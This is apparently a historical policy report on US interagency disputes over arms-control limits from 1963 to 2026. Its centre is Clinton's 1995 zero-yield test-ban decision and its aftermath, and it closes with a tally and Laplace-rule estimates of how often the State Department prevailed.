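The Energy Department had asked JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government on defence, what small tests would actually be good for. Drell chaired the study, and its 14 authors included veteran weapon designers. The conclusions, in Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), *Nuclear Testing*, are dated 3 August. They took each possible yield in turn:

- Hydronuclear tests below four pounds require such drastic changes to the warhead that they reveal little about the real one.
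- Tests of up to 100 tons give a partial and "possibly misleading" picture.
- Tests of about 500 tons would be useful, but only if they continued indefinitely, because the point would be to check parts that factories had remade years later.
- Fixing a really serious fault would probably take a test above ten kilotons, for which the United States could use its right to withdraw.

This left very little room for a compromise. Allowing tests big enough to be useful would, in the panel's words, amount to "remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty", and the smaller tests that could be allowed under a ban were barely worth doing. The panel also said that the existing warheads were reliable, and that engineers could make them more so with simple steps such as adding more hydrogen gas.

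In their JASON study, Drell and colleagues conceded that 500-ton tests could add to long-term confidence in the stockpile. Supporters of testing still quote that concession. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) cites the study's sentence about hydrogen gas but leaves out its judgement that such tests deserved a lower priority than maintaining the warheads by other means.

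The study became public almost at once. On 4 August a senator quoted it out of context on the Senate floor while arguing for $50 million for hydronuclear tests, and the Energy Department released the full summary the same day.

There were also diplomatic reasons for a complete ban. France had announced in June that it would resume testing in the South Pacific, which drew worldwide protest, and on 10 August it tried to limit the damage by endorsing a complete ban. Clinton sent Yeltsin a letter that night, Washington time. The letter, in the Clinton Library file, shows how stuck the talks were. Russia had proposed allowing experiments with yields of up to ten tons, more than 5,000 times the American figure. Clinton told Yeltsin that a treaty allowing this would not be "truly 'comprehensive'" and would break the promise both countries had made at the NPT conference.

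He also admitted that other governments besides Russia rejected the four-pound limit because they thought it gave the United States a unilateral advantage. He wrote that he did "not agree" but was prepared to take their concerns into account. A treaty with any threshold would also allow countries outside the NPT to run small tests legally and improve their own weapons.

By August, a four-pound limit had little support abroad, and JASON thought it had little value. Clinton could either raise the limit to a level that made the treaty pointless or lower it to zero. No single source proves that this reasoning decided Clinton's choice, but it explains why the Pentagon's push for 500 tons may have hurt its own cause by making a small exception harder to defend.

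Yeltsin agreed to the zero-yield limit in October. By this report's definition, the arms-control side won, because Clinton adopted the stricter limit after the Pentagon had argued against it. If Miller is right that Perry eventually supported the limit, Clinton did not have to overrule his defense secretary on the final day. O'Leary and ACDA deserve most of the credit.

### What the Pentagon got in return

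Clinton announced six safeguards along with the decision. ACRONYM traces several of them to JASON's recommendations:

- a "stockpile stewardship" programme to maintain the warheads using computers, lasers and experiments without nuclear yield;
- continued support for the weapons laboratories;
- a basic ability to resume testing;
- research into better ways of detecting other countries' tests;
- more intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes;
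- readiness to withdraw if the government could no longer certify an essential warhead.

The last of these came with a new annual procedure. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, said that the secretaries of defense and energy would report on the stockpile, with advice from the laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. If the two secretaries lost confidence in a critical warhead, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. This procedure gave the Pentagon much of what it had wanted from the ten-year exit, with an opportunity to raise concerns every year instead of once.

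In his carefully worded statement, Clinton said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that the country could manage without tests. He said only that the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the stewardship programme. In his *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (Clinton, 1995), he thanked them and the secretary of state for the time they had devoted to the review.

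The stewardship programme was expensive. Soon after the 1993 decision, the White House set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons work. Livermore got a $3.5 billion laser complex when some in the administration thought the laboratory was redundant. Florick, who opposed zero yield, put the cost of stewardship at $70 billion over 20 years and suggested that the Energy Department had changed its position on testing to get the money. Von Hippel, who supported zero yield, also thinks the money mattered, because the laser helped Livermore survive. The spending did not weaken the ban, which still covered every nuclear explosion.

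### Thirteen days in the Senate

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Florick had already warned that a Republican Senate might refuse a zero-yield treaty. James Sweeney, ACDA's chief science adviser, had told him that approval would take three or four years.

The treaty went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, had no interest in advancing it. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, said the tests showed "the irrelevance of U.S. action" on the treaty, and Helms called the treaty "scarcely more than a sham", according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

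In the summer of 1999 Senate Democrats pressed Helms and Lott to let the treaty come up. On 30 September Lott offered to take it out of Helms's committee and hold a debate and vote almost immediately, and the Democrats accepted. The treaty's supporters had not counted their votes nearly as well as its opponents had. Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had by then been quietly collecting promises from colleagues to vote no, as von Hippel recounts.

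The Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings, from 5 to 7 October, and the Foreign Relations Committee held one. Both sides soon saw that the treaty would lose, and many senators wanted a postponement. But Lott had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so a few objecting senators could block any change. The Senate voted on 13 October, 13 days after Lott's offer (Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016)). Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted against the treaty, as did one independent. Four Republicans and 44 Democrats voted in favour, and one Democrat voted "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of two thirds.

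### Was it a Pentagon victory?

At the 2025 symposium, Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, gave a common account of Clinton's treaty, saying that it "was opposed by the Pentagon and all of the national nuclear weapon laboratories" and that a majority of the Senate rejected it. Both claims are roughly accurate, but the Pentagon's opposition dates from 1995, years before the Senate vote.

By October 1999 the Pentagon's leadership had gone from opposing the test ban treaty to supporting it. Defense Secretary William Cohen, a former Republican senator, asked the Armed Services Committee to approve it. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee that the chiefs supported ratification with the safeguards. They had a straightforward reason to support it, since the United States had already stopped testing and the treaty would hold other countries to the same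 rule. A witness at an earlier Senate hearing had said that the country had "no plans and no military requirements to test".

The laboratory directors were much less helpful. They told the committee that the warheads were currently safe and reliable, but that they could not guarantee this indefinitely without tests because the stewardship programme was still years from being proven. Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most doubtful and worried that other countries would cheat at yields too low to detect. Clinton had conceded in 1995 that American sensors would probably miss very small tests. Drell's 1993 warning seems right in hindsight, since the directors never became the advocates the treaty needed.

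Six former defense secretaries who had served Republican presidents also wrote to the Senate against the treaty. Outside groups opposed it too, including the Heritage Foundation, where Spring (1999) called it "a dangerous agreement" in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*.

It is doubtful that any of this testimony changed much. Most of the Republicans who voted no had probably committed themselves before the hearings began, and 50 of 54 Republicans voting the same way looks more like a party position than a response to technical evidence. The directors' doubts gave those senators a respectable reason to vote no. Stronger support from the directors might have won over a few of them, but would be unlikely to have won the 19 additional votes that ratification needed.

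So the Senate vote was a defeat for both the State Department and the Pentagon. The safeguards had persuaded the military to support the treaty, but they did very little to reassure senators who thought other countries would cheat. After the vote, Clinton and Madeleine Albright asked John Shalikashvili, who had been chairman of the Joint Chiefs when they wanted 500-ton tests, to find out what might change senators' minds. In January 2001 he reported strong support for the treaty (Shalikashvili (2001), in *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

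### The moratorium outlives the vote

The United States kept to its moratorium anyway. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not resume testing. His secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said in 2007 that the administration could give no guarantees about the future. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought the country probably should ratify if it could verify compliance. Obama never asked for a vote because his officials did not want to try without 67 senators in support.

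American law no longer prohibits nuclear tests. The 1992 amendment's ban ends if another country tests, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so since 1996. The moratorium is a presidential policy, like Obama's limits on landmines, but it has lasted 34 years, partly because the military hasn't needed to test. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

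### Trump's order

At the end of October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons immediately, "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the Energy Department, not the Department of War, runs nuclear tests, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. It also wasn't clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights.

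His officials left it unclear. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called resuming tests a "very responsible" way to maintain deterrence. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests "are not nuclear explosions". Admiral Richard Correll, the new head of Strategic Command, told Congress that neither China nor Russia had conducted a nuclear explosive test, and then Senator Tom Cotton announced that the CIA believed both had. The symposium edited by Trachtenberg collects these statements. Energy was the most cautious department, as it had been under O'Leary.

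The State Department supplied the main argument for Trump's order. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

DiNanno said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Another State official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event a seismic magnitude of 2.75. He said its yield was unknown because decoupling could have weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more. The international organisation that monitors the treaty confirmed only that its instruments had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Schneider suggests that these may have been two nuclear tests.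 The signals are too faint to establish that on their own, and Yeaw said the American conclusion also relied on other information, which outsiders cannot check.

Miller argues that Russia and China cannot be violating the treaty, because it never defined "zero yield" and neither country responded when the United States circulated its own strict interpretation. But Yeltsin publicly endorsed a zero-yield ban in 1995, so the Russian government at least knew what the Americans meant by it.

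### Would new tests help?

Schneider argues that hidden tests of a few hundred tons would let China check its warheads' first stages and develop small new ones, while the United States relies on simulations. At the symposium he also pointed to the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. When testing resumed, scientists found serious faults in warheads deployed during the moratorium, including many of those on Polaris submarine missiles. Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official, described a warhead still in service that failed a test before 1992. Engineers changed the design but never confirmed the repair with a second test, and the cause of the failure remains unexplained.

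Scheber's case is probably the more worrying of the two. In 1995, Drell and colleagues looked at past faults and blamed most of them on incomplete design work done with weaker computers, which answers the Polaris example fairly well. They also said they were persuaded that designers had corrected the known problems, but an unexplained failure leaves more room for doubt.

Opponents of testing argue mainly that other countries would learn more from new tests than the United States would. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, far more than China, and has better computers to make use of the data. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. Supporters of testing reply that countries test for their own reasons and that Russia and China are already doing so. That argument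 is stronger for small hidden tests than for large ones, which neither country could hide and neither has carried out since the 1990s.

Miller, who fought for low-yield tests in 1995, now thinks the United States should not resume testing. The annual reviews created by Clinton's safeguards have never recommended a test, and he would rather spend the money on new weapons. He says he will change his mind if a review recommends one.

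The official goal is to be ready to conduct a full test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision, and the NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010.

The United States is not known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. On 30 September 2026, 11 months after the order, the agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). The blast imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick (2026)), the kind that State accuses China of hiding. Better detection of other countries' tests was one of the safeguards that Clinton promised in 1995.

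## What happened in other disputes over arms control?

Clinton's six safeguards followed a precedent from 1963, when John F. Kennedy made four similar promises to the Joint Chiefs to get them to accept a narrower test ban. In that dispute and several later ones, State or ACDA argued for the stricter limit. But in 1995 a State Department lawyer opposed a ban on blinding lasers months before the defense secretary accepted one. In 2016 the secretary of state reportedly sided with the Pentagon over the first use of nuclear weapons.

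### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allows them underground. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American, British and Soviet negotiators had tried since 1958 to ban all tests. They settled for a partial ban because they could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests.

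ACDA, then two years old, worked for the wider ban. Goodby, who was on its staff, later cited the negotiations as an example of what a small agency with direct access to the president could do under the right conditions. The Joint Chiefs opposed the wider ban and accepted the limited one on four conditions, known as Safeguards A to D. They wanted an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume the banned kinds of test, and better detection of Soviet tests. Kennedy agreed to all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

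The chiefs were still checking on these promises 14 years later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), a declassified digest of their advice under Jimmy Carter. In July 1977 they sent the defense secretary their 15th status report on the safeguards. They rated readiness to test as adequate but support for underground testing and the laboratories as only "marginally adequate". Kennedy's concession had given them a regular opportunity to request funding, and they asked for more money for the laboratories.

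The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's conclusion that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The museum also quotes a more favourable view, that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. The arms-control side partly won. American tests in the open air ended, but the underground tests the Pentagon wanted became routine.

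ACDA returned to the comprehensive ban under Lyndon Johnson. According to the agency's administrative history, released by the LBJ Library (2025), the Joint Chiefs said in a discussion around December 1964 that they did not oppose a "truly effective" ban with adequate verification, but complained that ACDA was relying on developments that were only "prospective". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a review first, and no public hint in the meantime that the United States might accept fewer inspections. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, speaking for State, agreed that a review was desirable. ACDA seems to have been ready to move sooner than either the State Department or the Pentagon.

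### Biological weapons, 1969

Pentagon leaders disagreed with each other about biological weapons. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, recommended a study of the American biological and chemical programmes in April 1969 because he expected public criticism of them. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, largely agreed. The studies began on 28 May and reached the National Security Council on 10 November.

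By then Laird and the State Department favoured giving up biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with them. On 25 November Nixon sided with Laird and State. He renounced biological weapons altogether, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence.

The military kept its chemical weapons, though Nixon promised not to use them first. It also kept tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon's officials maintained that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical and biological warfare, covered neither. Influential senators disagreed, which delayed approval of both the Protocol and the new Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department's historians note that the Senate approved neither treaty in Nixon's first term. It approved both in December 1974.

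The arms-control side won, but the Secretary of Defense supported it, so the State Department did not have to overcome opposition from the entire Pentagon. Biological weapons were also easy to give up because they take days to disable an enemy and may infect the wrong people, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Carter's unfinished test ban

Carter wanted the complete test ban that Kennedy had failed to get. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs told Harold Brown, the defense secretary, that such a ban was not in the country's best interests. Formal talks with the Soviet Union and Britain began that October anyway.

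The chiefs had two main objections. First, they wanted to use tests to find and correct faults in aging warheads and to fit existing warheads to new missiles. Second, they thought the United States could not detect very small Soviet explosions. If the Soviets set off such explosions while the Americans obeyed the treaty, Soviet designers would keep their skills and American designers would lose theirs.

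Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and ACDA director Paul Warnke argued that a test ban would help stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. During a recess in the talks, they urged Carter in *Comprehensive Test Ban Negotiations* to preserve the talks' momentum and take advantage of the Soviet leaders' willingness to agree. They also wanted to bring countries without nuclear weapons into the process so that more of them would sign.

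The two sides also fought over procedure. In March 1978 State and ACDA recommended that Carter order a study of ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. They had not consulted the Pentagon or the Energy Department. Pentagon officials received the proposal one day before it was due to reach the president. They drafted a protest for Brown to sign, complaining about the lack of consultation and opposing even the study. They wrote that the planned arsenal would need all the material that American reactors could make through 1985.

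To slow things down, the chiefs told Warnke three times in four days in early June that the delegation in Geneva should get no new instructions until Washington had settled its whole negotiating strategy.

Carter had by then made his main decision. In a directive of 20 May (Brzezinski 1978, *Comprehensive Test Ban*; date from the archive record), he chose a treaty that would last a fixed number of years and permit very small nuclear experiments. The United States could test again when the treaty expired, but only for safety and reliability, and not if such tests proved unnecessary. This was already a compromise, but ten days later the chiefs told Brown that it still carried "significant military risks".

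The chiefs then lost an argument about verification. Negotiators were to propose seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to detect underground tests. On 16 June the chiefs refused to approve an instruction to the negotiators because they thought the proposed network would make a zero-yield ban "essentially unverifiable". Five days later they dropped the objection, despite still having serious reservations. They recorded that their position on verification "had been overruled", which is a plainer acknowledgement of a military defeat than most documents in these disputes contain.

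That September the chiefs wrote directly to Vance that they had found no "causative" link between a test ban and other countries' decisions about nuclear weapons, which they said depended on how those countries saw their vital interests. They also asked what good a treaty lasting three to five years would do if the United States announced in advance that it might resume testing. The question was fair, but the short duration and the option to resume testing were there largely to reassure people like the chiefs. Each concession to the military made the treaty less useful for the purpose State and ACDA had given for it.

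The Pentagon's civilians were sometimes more flexible than its officers. In January 1978 a civilian assistant secretary and the director of the Joint Staff both accepted ACDA's idea of voluntary rather than mandatory inspections. But when a working group led by the civilians prepared a paper on which small tests to permit, the chiefs objected that it left out the larger yields they wanted. The chiefs also advised leaving the numbers blank in a sample definition of a nuclear explosion, to avoid "political sensitivity to 'kiloton' levels".

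By September 1979 the American position allowed experiments of up to 100 pounds. The chiefs still wanted a higher limit, but censors have removed their figure. They also insisted that the United States keep testing until the treaty and its verification agreement took effect, and it did keep testing throughout the negotiations. The arms-control side had partly won inside the executive branch, but the talks ended in 1980 without a treaty, so the limit never took effect and the military gave up nothing.

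### Reading the ABM Treaty, 1985 to 1987

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defences. But an attached note, Agreed Statement D, dealt separately with future defences using "other physical principles", such as lasers.

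On a strict reading, Article V covered these future devices too, so neither country could test them in space. On a permissive reading, the treaty restricted only their deployment. Until 6 October 1985, American officials had told Congress and the allies that the strict reading was correct. That day, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development.

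Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan and to Secretary of State George Shultz who had helped negotiate the treaty, answered McFarlane the next day. He conceded in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the law was ambiguous, and based his case on prudence. He argued that the strict reading left room for the whole planned programme, $26 billion over five years. Changing it would start a quarrel with Congress, the allies and the Soviets over a freedom that SDI would not need for some time.

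Nitze also pointed to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States called it a violation, an accusation that depended on reading the treaty as a whole. If American lawyers took single sentences out of context to exempt lasers from the treaty's limits, Soviet lawyers could defend the radar in the same way. Nitze recorded that the defense secretary's office was "strongly in favor" of claiming the new freedom immediately.

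In *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, a White House directive of 11 October 1985, Reagan called the permissive reading of the treaty "fully justified" but kept SDI within the strict one. He admitted that this slowed the research and raised its cost, and he made it conditional on the programme receiving the support it needed.

It's hard to tell whose argument decided it. The document list in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* mentions an aide's handwritten notes of the 11 October meeting but says no minutes were found. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* traced the decision to criticism from NATO allies. Shultz also had Reagan's confidence. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes Shultz, rather than Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, as the president's "indispensable adviser" by the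 start of the second term.

The Pentagon tried again a year later. Ikle, its policy chief, told Weinberger that research had moved "much faster than political roadblocks have been cleared away" (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*). Weinberger put the case to Reagan in the Situation Room on 3 February 1987. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), a note-taker's reconstruction rather than a transcript, show how he argued it.

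Weinberger wanted to test interceptors that would orbit in "garages" and destroy missiles by hitting them. He said sixty garages might destroy some 2,000 weapons. Under the strict reading, the next space test, Delta 181, had to aim for a near miss, which he called "a silly way to test". He wanted permission to restructure the programme at once, and thought this might not need to be announced. He called the permissive reading the "legally correct interpretation", which made the other side seem to be defending an error.

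Shultz did not dispute the label. "I agree with Cap [Weinberger]," he said, but he wanted five or six months first to finish the legal research and win over Congress, which had already restricted SDI spending to the strict reading. His legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, was preparing the case for the permissive reading.

The Joint Chiefs did not fully support Weinberger either. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, said they favoured SDI but did not know enough to choose a system for deployment in 1993. Shultz reminded the meeting of the chiefs' unanimous view that a Soviet departure from the treaty would not benefit the United States. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, also wanted to move to the permissive reading, but he wanted to check some new legal evidence first.

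Then Shultz left for a hearing in Congress. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" Reagan asked. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, warned that Congress could cut SDI's funding if Reagan surprised it, and Adelman agreed. Weinberger handed Reagan the 1985 directive. Reagan read parts of it aloud and concluded that it allowed what he had suggested.

Somebody leaked the discussion. Carlucci's staff wrote in the talking points for the next meeting, on 10 February, that the leak had made it "virtually impossible for the President simply to restructure the SDI program". The President would have to take time to prepare Congress and the allies, as Shultz had asked.

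The papers for that meeting, printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, label the options by department. Defense proposed not to deploy advanced defences before 1991 and to accept no new limits on testing. State wanted to stay in the treaty through 1996 and negotiate thresholds with the Soviets for the power and optics size of lasers and the speed of interceptors. Either country could freely test devices below the thresholds, which would not count as missile-defence components. Weinberger did not want to haggle over "how many watts" a laser could have. Shultz refused to discuss his own option because he thought it would leak and be lost.

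Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and key allies, with a first report due by 2 March (the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 261*). Later that year Nitze asked the SDI office which tests the permissive reading would make possible. The office's director, General James Abrahamson, and his staff refused to discuss the details, according to a memo in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, so State was arguing about the programme without seeing its plans.

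SDI stayed within the strict reading of the ABM Treaty for the rest of Reagan's presidency. The arms-control side won on the practical limit, but Shultz had given up the legal principle and was defending a delay in applying the looser reading. The delay lasted because Congress controlled the funding. The treaty survived until George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

In January 1995 Michael Matheson, a State Department legal adviser and the American delegate to talks on the CCW, opposed a ban on lasers that blind people. He said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In February Clinton told two members of Congress that work on lasers would take time from landmines, which the CCW forum was also discussing.

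The weapon closest to production was the Army's rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. The Army called it a device for finding and destroying enemy optics, but binoculars and gun sights concentrate a laser beam onto the eye behind them. The Army also said the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a Human Rights Watch report, describes a plan to buy about 2,500 of the systems for $275 million.

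Some of the pressure to stop came from inside the military. Earlier that year Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia, had forbidden his troops to use experimental lasers to dazzle or flash-blind people. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. According to Arkin, the Pentagon's internal debate that summer was intense and often emotional.

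On 31 August the Army signed the production contract. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support an international ban. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had agreed to the new wording. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon civilian, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

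The phrase "unenhanced vision" was an escape clause because it left out anyone looking through binoculars or a gun sight, who would be a likely target. Human Rights Watch thought the wording seemed designed to let every existing American laser weapon programme go ahead, including the Army's rifle.

At the conference in Vienna that autumn, the Americans got the same phrase into the treaty. They also won an exemption for accidental eye injuries and for lasers aimed at optical equipment. Matheson explained that a vaguer rule might expose soldiers to war crimes charges if they blinded someone by mistake. Germany answered that, without a precise ban, its soldiers were more likely to be the victims.

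Perry then went further than the treaty required. On 12 October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle, after the Army had spent $23 million on it. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had concluded the weapon had little real value. The backpack it needed was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else.

Human Rights Watch deserves some of the credit, because it had exposed the programmes that spring. Three years later, its *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers but seemed to be turning others into "dazzlers", meant to overwhelm the eye briefly. The Senate had still not approved the protocol, and the United States did not join it until 2009.

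There is no public evidence that State urged the Pentagon to make this change. The dispute was between the Army and Perry's office, with Congress and campaigners applying pressure from outside. State's negotiators defended the old policy until Perry dropped it.

### First use of nuclear weapons, 2016

The United States has never promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war. In 2010 Barack Obama narrowed the circumstances in which it might do so, but he kept the option of responding with them to a chemical or biological attack or a large conventional one. In June 2016 Ben Rhodes, one of his closest advisers, said the administration would look for further ways to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. By the end of August the national security cabinet had met three times on the subject, according to Reif and Kimball (2016), two arms-control advocates.

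Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and Secretary of State John Kerry both opposed a pledge of no first use. Physics Today's *US officials express opposition to Obama's "no first use" nuclear proposal* (2016), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz opposed it too. They argued that Britain, France, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, and that a pledge might lead such countries to develop their own nuclear weapons programmes. Several allies had also objected.

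The Congressional Research Service (2016) gives the same account of Kerry's position, but it too relied on press reports. No memo from Kerry is public, and the newspapers depended on leaks from closed meetings. The story is probably right, since the accounts agree and one would expect the State Department to be concerned about allies.

Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, raised a different worry, that a change could weaken deterrence at an uncertain time. Air Force officials argued that ambiguity gives a president more options in a crisis.

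Reif and Kimball replied that American conventional forces were strong enough to defeat any non-nuclear attack, and that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe. They quoted a 2007 report, by a group that had included both Carter and Moniz, that called nuclear weapons "much less credible" as a deterrent to conventional, chemical or biological attacks. On the allies, they answered that American forces could still retaliate against any nuclear attack on Japan or South Korea, so those countries would be as well protected from nuclear attack as before. James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also supported a pledge. He and the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair wrote that using nuclear weapons first against Russia or China would endanger the survival of the United States and its allies.

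In September 2016, Sanger and Broad reported in *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* that Obama would probably abandon the idea of pledging not to use nuclear weapons first, after his top security advisers argued against it. He never made the pledge. The proposal had support in the White House and among former officials, but no cabinet member was known to champion it. State's knowledge of what allies would accept had helped the case for a zero-yield test ban in 1995, but this time it counted against the stricter limit.

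## How often did the State Department prevail, and under what conditions?

In eleven documented disputes with the Pentagon between 1963 and 2016, the arms-control side won four, partly won four and lost three. The State Department argued for the stricter limit in only about five of the eleven. In several others it agreed with the Pentagon, while ACDA, the Energy Department or White House aides argued for restraint.

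The table lists the disputes first, then five decisions on which the two departments had no real disagreement.

| Decision | State Department | Pentagon | Result then | Five years later | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Lukewarm; ACDA led | Chiefs against a full ban, defense secretary for it | Partly won | In force | Four safeguards |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | For giving them up | Defense secretary agreed, chiefs objected | Won | In force | Chemical weapons kept |
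| Ban on multiple warheads, 1969–72 | Unclear; ACDA's director for it | Against | Lost | No ban | None |
| Carter's test ban, 1978 | For it, with ACDA | Chiefs against | Partly won | No treaty | Fixed term, tiny tests allowed |
| ABM Treaty, 1985–87 | For keeping to the strict reading | Defense secretary against, chiefs lukewarm | Won | Treaty in force | Legal principle conceded |
| Test moratorium, 1993 | Against; Energy led | Against | Won | No tests | Guaranteed weapons budget at Energy |
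| Zero-yield test ban, 1995 | Divided; Energy and ACDA led | Against, until the defense secretary gave way | Won | No tests, but Senate had rejected the treaty | Six safeguards |
| Landmine policy, 1996 | Albright for a stricter limit | Chiefs against, some officials for | Partly won | In force | Smart mines and Korean stocks kept |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Divided | Against | Lost | Still outside | None |
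| Landmines outside Korea, 2014 | Unknown | Chairman defended the mines, defense secretary backed the limit | Partly won | In force | Korea exception |
| No first use, 2016 | Against | Against | Lost | No pledge | None |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Followed the Pentagon | Army against a ban, defense secretary for a narrow one | No dispute | Still outside the protocol | Loose wording |
| Landmine promise dropped, 2004 | Defended the change | For | No dispute | In force | None |
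| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Against | Against | No dispute | Still outside | None |
| Cluster shells for Ukraine, 2023 | For, with misgivings | For | No dispute | Too early | Ukrainian assurances |
| Order to resume nuclear tests, 2025 | For | For | No dispute | Too early | None |

This count deliberately leaves out a few decisions. Clinton's 1998 promise to sign the landmine treaty was a bargain with Senator Leahy, and State and the Pentagon were on the same side by the time the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Trump cancelled landmine limits twice and Biden restored them once, but what State argued each time is not publicly known.

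State can fairly claim to have argued for the limit in five disputes: biological weapons, Carter's test ban, the ABM Treaty and the two landmine decisions of the 1990s. It won two, partly won two and lost one. Counting the landmine decisions is generous, because Albright was ambassador to the United Nations in 1996, not yet secretary of state, and only some of the department's officials wanted to sign in 1997. State sided with the Pentagon more often than it opposed it, in at least seven of the sixteen decisions and probably in an eighth, the zero-yield ban.

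Seven of the eight wins and partial wins were still in effect five years later. The exception is Carter's test ban, which never took effect. Five years is a lenient test, though, since Trump cancelled Obama's landmine limit four months after it reached that mark.

### What eleven disputes can prove

If the State Department won *w* of *n* disputes, a simple estimate of its chance of winning the next one is (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace devised this rule in the eighteenth century, and people still use it when they have few observations. It is based on the assumption that, before any disputes are counted, every chance of winning from zero to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record.

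The arms-control side won 4 of 11 disputes if partial wins count as losses and 8 if they count as wins, which gives estimates of 5/13 (38 percent) and 9/13 (69 percent). For State's own five disputes, the corresponding estimates are 43 and 71 percent.

These numbers are very uncertain. On the same assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true chance is between 15 and 65 percent for the 38 percent figure, and between 43 and 90 percent for the 69 percent figure. The table therefore doesn't show whether the arms-control side usually wins or loses.

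Small changes in coding also change the result a lot. If the ABM dispute counts as a partial win, because Secretary of State George Shultz gave up the legal principle, the lower estimate falls to 31 percent. The evidence is thin for three of the eleven disputes: the multiple-warhead ban, the 2014 landmine limits and no first use. Excluding them raises the range to 50 to 80 percent, mostly because they include two of the State Department's three losses.

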